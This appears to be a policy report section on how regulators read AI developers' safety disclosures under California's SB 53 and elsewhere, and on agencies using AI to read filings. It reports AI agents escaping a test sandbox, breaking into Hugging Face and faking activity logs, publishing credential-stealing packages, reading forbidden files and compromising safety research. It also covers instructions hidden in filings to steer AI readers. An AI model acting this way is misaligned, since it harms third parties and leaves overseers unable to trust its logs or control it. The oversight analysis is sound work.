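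IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, without having published a safety framework for severe risks, while xAI had published one and scored 14. An official deciding which companies to worry about would therefore get a very different list from the index than from checking which companies had published frameworks. The index mostly covers how a company builds and distributes its models, which is useful to customers and researchers but is little help in judging whether the company could stop a dangerous release.

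Smaller developers seem to leave out safety information too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's design, test scores and computing needs, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed how far people could interpret what the model was doing.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that the evidence most important for a decision may stay inside the company. If so, a government that wants this evidence will have to ask for it, and the published documents are mainly useful for working out what to ask.

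### Whether shorter documents would help

Long system cards take a long time to read, and much of their text repeats earlier cards. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the November card's section on training and previous versions, and he now concentrates on what is new.

The argument for keeping the detail is that outsiders use it to find problems. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the 319-page card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that tests by a British government institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and that the model had become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs. Anthropic disclosed these results, but the researchers thought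 it had given them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

A shorter card by the same company might have kept the headline and dropped the results. But the example also supports the case for shorter cards, since an official with only an afternoon to read this one could have stopped at the headline.

The September card shows that a summary can lose information, even though its four-page executive summary contains plenty of bad news. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and described how the model had exploited a flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace rare experts in biology.

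It does not mention the exercise on the engineered crop fungus, which bears directly on Anthropic's conclusion. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Graders could not reliably tell these teams from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small, and the specialists did slightly better overall, so Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but an expert would want to know about the exercise before agreeing.

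OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate summary for GPT-6 Astra, begins with the fact that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Wagner wants those who submit information to filter it in this way. However, OpenAI chose what to include, and another company could be less candid.

The better remedy is to keep the full cards and set rules for the summary. A government could require every developer to list the results that got worse since its previous model, the tests that crossed a threshold, and the tests it had changed or dropped. Such a list might take two pages and would be hard to fill with reassuring prose. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that companies' cards are extremely hard to compare because their sections, measures and categories of risk differ, and the list would reduce that problem too. An official can only make sense of a list of changes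 after reading the document it updates, so someone in the office would still have to read at least one full card from each developer.

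## What California and other governments receive from AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires AI developers to send the state some information that they do not publish.

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). KPMG still counted only a few companies in August 2026, but thought the number could rise rapidly by 2030 (*State AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

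### What SB 53 requires

| Disclosure | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Updated at least yearly, with changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Report on a new frontier model | At release | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and officials it shares the report with |
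| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |

A large developer explains in its safety framework how it tests for catastrophic harm, protects against it and responds to dangerous incidents. The law lets the developer choose its methods but requires it to follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

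Outsiders can compare these published promises with what a company does. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation may be wrong, but the group did not need state files to make it.

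Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them the same way. An incident report needs only four items, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal website:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

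If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after filing its report may amend it but does not have to.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. With so few developers, it may be hard to write a report that is both anonymous and useful. If five developers had three incidents between them, a description detailed enough to learn from might well identify the developer involved.

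### Who reads the reports

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its online portal for AI reports, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, is also open to the public. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The same section of the law does not require it to review the summaries of internal-use risk, so the office could leave them unread, as the SEC did with most brokers' 17-H forms.

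The Cal OES page on the law does not list how many staff read the filings, their budget or how many reports have arrived. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The yearly reports should help, but they only have to cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If a backlog built up, as it did at EPA, incidents it had not yet reviewed could be missing from the totals.

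Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject. Michael Chen joined the office after he co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53. Another co-author is now at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a trend, but they illustrate that the office has to recruit from the same small group as the companies whose reports it reads.

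### The hack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the event with the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

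| Category | What makes it reportable | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injuries |
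| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | The closest match |

Some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. But SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had told the models to hack in the test, but not to leave the test environment, so it is debatable whether the exclusion should cover what they did next. Cal OES's reading of the law is reasonable, but a stricter official might have read it differently.

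A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. This is sensible as a general rule. Cal OES does not need a report every time an employee clicks on a malicious link, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned against criteria that bring in too much information. But an AI model breaking into another company is much closer to the loss of control that the law was meant to address.

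Lawmakers had set a high threshold for reports. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have required reports of more incidents, and warned in 2025 that having less information might make it harder for governments to address future harms. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" when the law passed that none of the developers met its thresholds for a report.

The hack was one of several such incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The public knows about most of these cases because the companies chose to disclose them, and there is no reliable way to estimate how many other incidents companies have not disclosed.

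California's first problem therefore seems to be too few reports, while the FDA's is too many. Reporting of the Hugging Face hack failed at the first of the five steps a filing goes through, because the law did not require OpenAI to file anything. A faster triage system or a better database at Cal OES would have made no difference.

### What lower thresholds would cover

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

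LawAI, a legal research group, recommends a much longer list in proposed amendments that appear alongside its publication *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The table shows how each version would probably treat four invented events.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its test environment but touches nobody else's systems | Usually not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
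| A model under test steals another company's confidential data | Usually not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| A foreign state steals the weights of an unreleased model, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model materially helps someone kill one person with a chemical weapon | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |

OpenAI's wording fits the incident that had just embarrassed the company, but it would help little if the next surprise involved biology or a theft from the developer.

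LawAI prefers reporting categories based on events that anyone can observe, such as a cyberattack by a model. A developer can tell whether its model attacked someone, but it cannot be confident whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Drug companies that were unsure what to report sent the FDA too much, but AI developers may stay silent. SB 53's maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it gives developers little reason to report an event when they are unsure whether it qualifies.

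LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. Currently, an incident counts only if it involves a model above the computing threshold. Public data are not enough to confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was above it. As training methods become more efficient, dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold.

### How many reports that would mean

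In November 2026 the governor's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If a lower reporting threshold brought in 60 such reports a year, and each took 40 hours to read and follow up, the work would take 2,400 hours, or slightly more than one full-time employee. That workload would be small, even though 40 hours is nearly six times the seven hours that EPA spends on a chemical notice.

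LawAI's proposal also covers any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not harm results. If five developers each ran a million agent tasks a day, and a model got around a control in one of every 100,000 tasks, there would be 50 cases a day, or 18,250 a year. At seven hours each, they would occupy about 64 people full-time. Most would probably be trivial, such as an agent opening a file it did not need.

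These numbers are invented, but they show that changing a few words in a definition could take regulators from too few reports to far too many. The law could require a full report on each new kind of circumvention and only a count of repeats. The FDA's summary reports on medical devices worked similarly.

LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety. This requirement would cover incidents that no list anticipates. It would be hard to enforce against a developer that says it saw nothing important, although internal emails might later show that it did.

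For now, Cal OES has far fewer reports to read than the FDA ever did. If six large developers each send four risk summaries a year, the office receives 24, compared with the FDA's 24,000 reports every working day. One person could read them all, notice if one was missing and call the company. But 24 reports are too few for software that searches for patterns across thousands, so someone has to understand each one individually. The office will therefore probably run short of expertise before it runs short of reading time.

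### What a report would have told the state

If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI could have complied by reporting the date, the reason it qualified as a critical safety incident, a short description and the fact that it involved internal use. Cal OES would have learned less from that report than from OpenAI's own public account. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

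Voluntary disclosure also had limits. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but restricted them to an 18-day period and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, well before that period began. A regulator would want to know how the company responded to that activity, much as NHTSA needed to ask General Motors about its ignition switch.

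California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack under the state's existing powers. LawAI proposes going further by letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and examine the systems involved. It would also require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. These powers would help the office investigate events it already suspects are important, but its staff would still need to know what to ask.

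The quarterly summaries only have to cover the assessments of internal risk that a developer has carried out, so a developer can reduce what the state learns by assessing less. LawAI proposes replacing them with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk, including risks from AI that automates AI research. This would remove the incentive to assess less, though a developer could still assess the risks carelessly.

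### New York, Illinois and the European Union

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws in California, New York and Illinois take this approach, but incident reports go to a different office in each state.

| Government | Who receives incident reports | Normal deadline | Independent checks |
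|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Optional under SB 53 |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | Yearly audits, from 2028 at the earliest |
| European Union | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | "Without undue delay" | Not required by the AI Act |

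Officials get a warning sooner under the deadlines in New York and Illinois, but a company may know little after three days. The shorter deadlines probably would not have helped with the Hugging Face hack. KPMG describes critical safety incidents in the same terms for California, New York and Illinois, and New York moved closer to California's rules in negotiations before its governor signed the law.

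In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. This gives officials a second opinion, but the developer chooses the auditor, and the same arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The audit also cannot show whether the framework itself is adequate.

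The EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU also received a report of the Hugging Face hack, but LawAI doubts that this report proves the rules work. The AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

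In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The EU's reporting duty may also not cover incidents involving only unreleased models. The AI Office heard about the Hugging Face hack partly because one of the models involved was by then on sale, and perhaps partly because OpenAI wanted to be open about it.

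The US federal government has no comparable reporting law, but its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Testing gives staff experience that a written report cannot, and this should build their absorptive capacity, as doing research does for firms. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer could withdraw.

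One serious incident could require reports to Cal OES, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU. Each recipient would need its own expert to read what might be only a handful of reports a year. Sharing reports would help, but LawAI says SB 53 only arguably allows California to pass incident reports to other states and does not authorise it to share the internal-use summaries.

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not require a report to California. That would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but it could also leave Cal OES staff with hardly any reports to learn from.

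### From receiving reports to setting standards

On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order also called for broadening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover events like the Hugging Face hack. Two months later, the state published its recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor's office summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

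The report recommends more incident reporting and proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Developers would need to have their models independently tested throughout training and use. The state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

These powers would address a weakness of SB 53, which gives Cal OES little authority to act on the reports it receives. Using them would also require far more expertise. Officials who don't understand an incident report can already miss a warning. With these powers, they could also mistakenly order a shutdown that cuts off a service hospitals or banks rely on, or they might wait too long for fear of making that mistake. The recommendations still need legislation or regulations to take effect, so the state has some time to hire experts first.

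Two new laws could supply part of the expertise from outside. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In his order, Newsom told agencies to speed up work on both. The November report lists mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal, which suggests that the two laws make assessors available but don't require developers to use them.

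A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but licences and conflict-of-interest rules were not enough to make Gujarat's auditors honest. California's officials would also need to know enough to recognise a poor assessment. Otherwise, they would rely on a verification organisation as the SEC relied on Enron's auditor.

Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make at the beginning, along with which companies to cover and how detailed safety frameworks should be. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. NHTSA's experience supports planning triage early, even though Cal OES might not have received any incident reports yet. Carmakers had sent NHTSA years of data under unsuitable codes before auditors examined the problem. Cal OES can still change its form after reading the first few reports, while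 there are only a handful of companies to consult.

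## Choosing which AI reports to read, and using AI to read them

An office that receives 24 risk summaries a year can read them all, but California's portal for AI incidents also accepts reports from the public, and nobody knows how many will come. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor listed about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. Projections in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) run from a decline to more than 2,500 a month worldwide by 2030, which is too wide a range for planning staff numbers. The paper also simulates a supervisor that receives twice as much work as it can handle and must choose which reports to process.

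### Four ways to choose

In the simulation, ordinary users send an average of 25 reports a month, organised crowdsourcing projects send 12, and experts send 5. Expert reports tend to concern more serious problems, and under the assumptions Cebrian and colleagues used, each takes about five times as much work on average as a user report. The 5 expert reports therefore need about as much effort as the 25 from users.

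Each report has an accessibility between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, and a number for the damage it could do. Its priority score is

log(1 + accessibility × damage)

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot reveals email addresses, a flaw with an accessibility of 0.7 and damage of 100. With natural logarithms, the report scores log(71), or about 4.3. An expert reports an obscure security flaw with an accessibility of 0.3 and damage of 1,000, which scores log(301), or about 5.7. The supervisor would process the expert's report first.

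Taking the logarithm does not change this order, but it matters when the supervisor adjusts the scores to cover different types of risk. If the supervisor has already chosen several security reports and halves the score of the next one, the expert's score falls from 5.7 to 2.9 and the user's report goes first. Without the logarithm, the expert's report would still go first, because half of 300 is more than 70.

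Cebrian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each policy. Each simulation covered 15 months, including three months at the start to measure the workload. The last column below divides average damage by average work.

| How the supervisor chooses | Average damage per report | Average work per report | Damage addressed per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| At random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
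| By priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| By priority, covering all risk types | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

When the supervisor chose reports by priority instead of taking them in order of arrival, the average damage per report it processed tripled. Serious reports took longer, so it would get through about 23% fewer reports overall, but it still addressed more than twice as much damage with the same effort.

Covering all types of risk reduced the damage addressed per unit of work only slightly, from 50 to 47. That difference may be due to chance. The first two policies differ by more than 3, even though both ignore damage and should do about equally well. A few extreme reports have a large effect on these averages.

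Cebrian and colleagues chose the parameters to resemble earlier findings about each kind of source, rather than estimating them from a regulator's records. They assumed that experts report more serious problems, so the priority policy unsurprisingly favoured experts.

The simulated supervisor also knows each report's accessibility and damage before processing it, whereas a real supervisor has to guess both. NHTSA's first screener gave low priority to cars that stalled, and a formula using his estimate of the damage would have done the same. The simulation therefore shows how much a good ranking helps, but not how an agency can produce one.

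### When ignored groups stop reporting

Cebrian and colleagues then let each group of sources become more willing to report when the supervisor processes a larger share of its reports than the group expected, and less willing when the share is smaller. Willingness can range from 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users' willingness to report starts at 1 and that they expect the supervisor to process half of their reports, but it processes only a tenth. If their willingness drops by 20% a month as a result, it reaches the minimum of 0.5 after four months. If reports fall in proportion, the supervisor gets about 12 a month from users instead of 25.

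In the simulation, processing reports about a risk also makes that risk rarer, while neglected risks become more common again. Expert reporting grew over time, and reporting by users and crowdsourcing projects declined. Problems with security and AI alignment became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back. Only ordinary users report those last two in the simulation, so the supervisor would hear less about them as they got worse. An official who saw only the falling number of reports might think the problems were going away.

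This feedback is plausible, but Cebrian and colleagues assumed it rather than measured it. It also applies mainly to people who report voluntarily, since AI developers must by law file certain reports whether or not anyone reads them. In California, the public portal would be the most vulnerable source, because Cal OES may review those reports but does not have to.

An agency could set aside a tenth of its reading time for reports chosen at random from the low-priority pile, which would reveal some of the mistakes in its ranking. It could also tell people what happened to the reports they sent.

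### A check against real conversations

To validate the simulation, Cebrian and colleagues applied the priority score to WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. They used 152,296 conversations with toxic content as stand-ins for reports. The program Detoxify rated each one for insults, threats and similar language, and the researchers calculated damage from the highest rating. They based accessibility on the number of exchanges, up to ten. Processing by priority dealt with the high-scoring conversations early, including many that processing in order of arrival left until later.

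This shows that the method works on a large set of real text, but not that the score identifies dangerous conversations, because a toxicity rating mainly measures offensive language. A ten-exchange argument full of insults, rated 0.95, would score 6.2, while a polite two-exchange request for help with a pathogen, rated 0.01, would score 0.7. The check also can't test the feedback, since none of the texts were reports sent to a supervisor.

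### How the FDA and the SEC use AI

Agencies can also use AI to read the reports. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. At the FDA, the number of listed uses rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, to help them read, write and summarise documents. A later version, Elsa 4.0, can search large collections of documents and turn scanned pages into searchable text. The FDA has also merged more than 40 systems for applications and submissions into one platform and begun connecting Elsa to it, so that staff don't have to upload each document. By April 2026 more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to the US health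 secretary, cited in Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

There is little evidence of how well Elsa works. The FDA's claim about time saved comes from one reviewer, who did in six minutes what used to take two to three days (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). The announcement of Elsa 4.0 gives no figures for time or accuracy. Some employees found the first version accurate and helpful, while others said it made mistakes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*).

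In a CNN report cited by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), current and former FDA officials said Elsa had cited studies that do not exist. One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." According to RAPS, FDA officials said Elsa cannot make things up when it works from a library of documents, but an outside expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* warned that models can make things up even when summarising documents. Restricting Elsa to a library should make it less likely to invent a study, but it could still misdescribe a real one or leave out an important result. Later versions may make fewer of these mistakes, but confirming that would require published error rates.

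The SEC moved more slowly with its reviews of company filings. In 2022 a contractor recommended using AI to help assign filings to staff, screen registration statements from repeat issuers, and document reviews of annual reports. The SEC Office of Inspector General reported that many of the contractor's recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025. In the office's survey of staff, only 24 of 109 thought any part of the filing process could be automated, but 49 of the 91 who explained their answers gave examples of what to automate, such as gathering financial ratios.

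The SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025. The agency's chairman listed faster review of disclosures among the task force's aims in a speech published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), but he gave no figures for accuracy or time saved.

### How an agency could measure accuracy

An agency could check an assistant by reading some of the reports it sets aside, but this takes a lot of reading when serious reports are rare. Suppose, as in the earlier screening example, that 5,000 reports arrive and staff can read 200. Staff then check a random 150 of the 4,800 reports the assistant set aside. If they find nothing serious, up to about 2% of the 4,800, or 96 reports, could still be serious. They would have to read about 1,500 to be reasonably confident that fewer than 10 were serious.

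A test that takes less work is to mix 50 old reports that turned out to be serious with the new ones. If the assistant flags all 50, it probably misses fewer than about 6% of similar reports. The agency should avoid famous cases, which may be in the assistant's training data. This test can't show whether the assistant would flag a new kind of danger, so random checks are still worthwhile.

### Whether cheap reading ends the overload

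Current models can process an entire 319-page system card and answer questions about it within minutes. Investors already use similar tools on company filings. They can ask whether a company has changed its accounting policies over several years and get an answer with citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). An official could use the same method to list every test that a developer has changed or dropped since its last system card.

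Knowing which of those changes matter is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and on research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings. That standard is high, and the tests did not include regulatory filings. But picking out key findings is a large part of what a regulator needs from a summary, and models that can take in a very long document are not necessarily good at finding what matters in it.

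Summaries also take time to read. The SEC receives about 4,700 filings a day, according to PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI?* If an AI assistant summarised every filing and employees spent two minutes on each summary, the reading would take 157 hours a day, or about 20 people working full-time. Many of these filings are routine, so the assistant would help more by leaving most of them out. Herbert Simon similarly argued that an office set up to handle information has to absorb more than it produces.

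Checking the assistant's work takes time too. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of output in Elsa. If they check everything, a task that Elsa finishes in six minutes could take them much of a day. If they check only some of the work, they save more time but depend more on Elsa being right.

AI also makes filings cheaper to write. In Takáts's model, cheaper reports lower the fine at which a bank starts reporting everything, so an AI tool that drafts reports could cause more over-reporting. Companies could also pad long filings with almost no extra work. One US air quality rule had already drawn 700,000 public comments by 2024, according to Caputo. Agencies can use AI to sort that many comments, but lobbyists can also use it to write more.

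Atkins argues that too much information can obscure more than it illuminates, and the SEC is considering shorter disclosures. But Bradford Levy, a University of Chicago professor who studies AI and financial markets, told Bloomberg Government that AI makes the push against long filings increasingly irrelevant. Levy is probably right about looking up facts, but length is still a problem for anyone who has to decide what a filing means as a whole, especially if companies use AI to make filings longer.

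### Filings written for a machine reader

Bloomberg Government reports that some companies already draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. It doesn't name the companies, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

Levy has his students try something similar in class. Some try to get a more favourable response from a model by reordering the paragraphs and sections of a company's disclosure, which they aren't allowed to rewrite. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

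Moving a section does not make any statement in the filing false, so disclosure law is a weak defence, as it is against needlessly complex reports. An agency can do more by changing how it reads filings. It could give the model one section at a time, or ask the same question several times with the sections in a different order each time. If the answer depends on the order, a person should read the filing. The agency could also set the order of the sections by rule, which would leave companies less room to experiment with it.

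A company could go further and hide instructions to the model in a filing, for example in white text on a white background. An agency could remove text that people can't see before giving the filing to a model, and the company would find it hard to explain innocently why the text was there. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Atkins said in November 2026 that AI depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs. Regulators get their inputs largely from companies that want a favourable reading.

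### A model made by the company under review

Regulators mostly use AI models that other organisations built. According to *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025), SEC staff use several large language models through outside vendors, and the agency may not have access to the code or weights of commercial systems. This is a bigger problem for an AI regulator, because the companies that make the most capable models also write the documents the regulator has to read.

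A model might rate its own developer's documents too favorably. There seems to be no direct evidence of this, but Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a developer used its model to help write a system card and the regulator used the same model to review it, the model could rate the card higher than it deserves.

A regulator could also have a competitor's model review each card and look into any disagreements. It could swap the developers' names in a document to see whether the assessment changes, though a model might still recognise the products from their test results. Running an openly available model on the agency's own computers would reduce its dependence on vendors, but the model may be less capable.

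Vendors also update their models, so the same question about the same filing may get a different answer a month later. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, certain changes to the model would require a new legal process, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. If a regulator discovered a fault, the dossier would also help it work out which past reviews to repeat.

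### Confidential files

The FDA runs Elsa on Google's cloud, in an environment that meets a high federal security standard, and says it does not train Elsa on companies' submissions. A similar arrangement would be more awkward for Cal OES, because Google's computers would process confidential risk summaries from Google's competitors. Contracts and encryption can reduce the risk of exposure, but the summaries might describe weaknesses that a developer has not yet fixed.

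An assistant that can read many companies' files and search the web creates another risk, because instructions hidden in one company's filing might lead it to put another company's secrets into a search. The FDA says Elsa searches the web through a secure feature and is not itself connected to the internet, which should make such a leak harder. An agency could also give the assistant access to only one company's files at a time, though this would make comparisons more difficult.

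An easier option for Cal OES is to have its staff read the few quarterly summaries without AI and use the AI assistant only for published system cards, which contain no secrets.

### Finding a passage and judging an argument

Machine reading could have helped with some of the Chevrolet Cobalt case, but perhaps not all of it. A current language model could probably have connected the five descriptions of the switch problem that NHTSA held under different categories.

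But GM's own service literature appeared to support the investigators' mistaken belief about the airbags' reserve power. A model with access to that literature might have repeated the mistake with a citation. To find the mistake, someone still had to doubt the literature and test a car.

Officials can divide the work on a safety argument in the same way. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, a model could find the crop fungus exercise that the executive summary left out, and point out that it bears on the company's conclusion about replacing rare experts. An official can check this in a few minutes by reading the passage, but no passage in the card can settle how much a small exercise with five teams should count against the conclusion.

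A model can also draft the strongest case against a developer's conclusion. An expert can examine each objection separately, so the draft is useful even if the model's overall verdict is unreliable. The expert still has to look for objections the model missed.

Atkins said that an algorithm "does not weigh credibility or assess intent", at least for the foreseeable future. He may be too pessimistic, but even if models become good at judging safety arguments, regulators will find it hard to confirm this. An agency can test a model's search by comparing the passages it finds with a list made by experts. It has far fewer known answers for checking a model's judgments of safety arguments, because a dangerous AI system may go for years without causing a disaster.

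For now, an agency needs its own experts to decide how far to trust a model's judgement, but it could be tempted to use AI in their place. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If it uses its AI tool, Elsa, to make up for those vacancies, it will have fewer people who can notice Elsa's mistakes.
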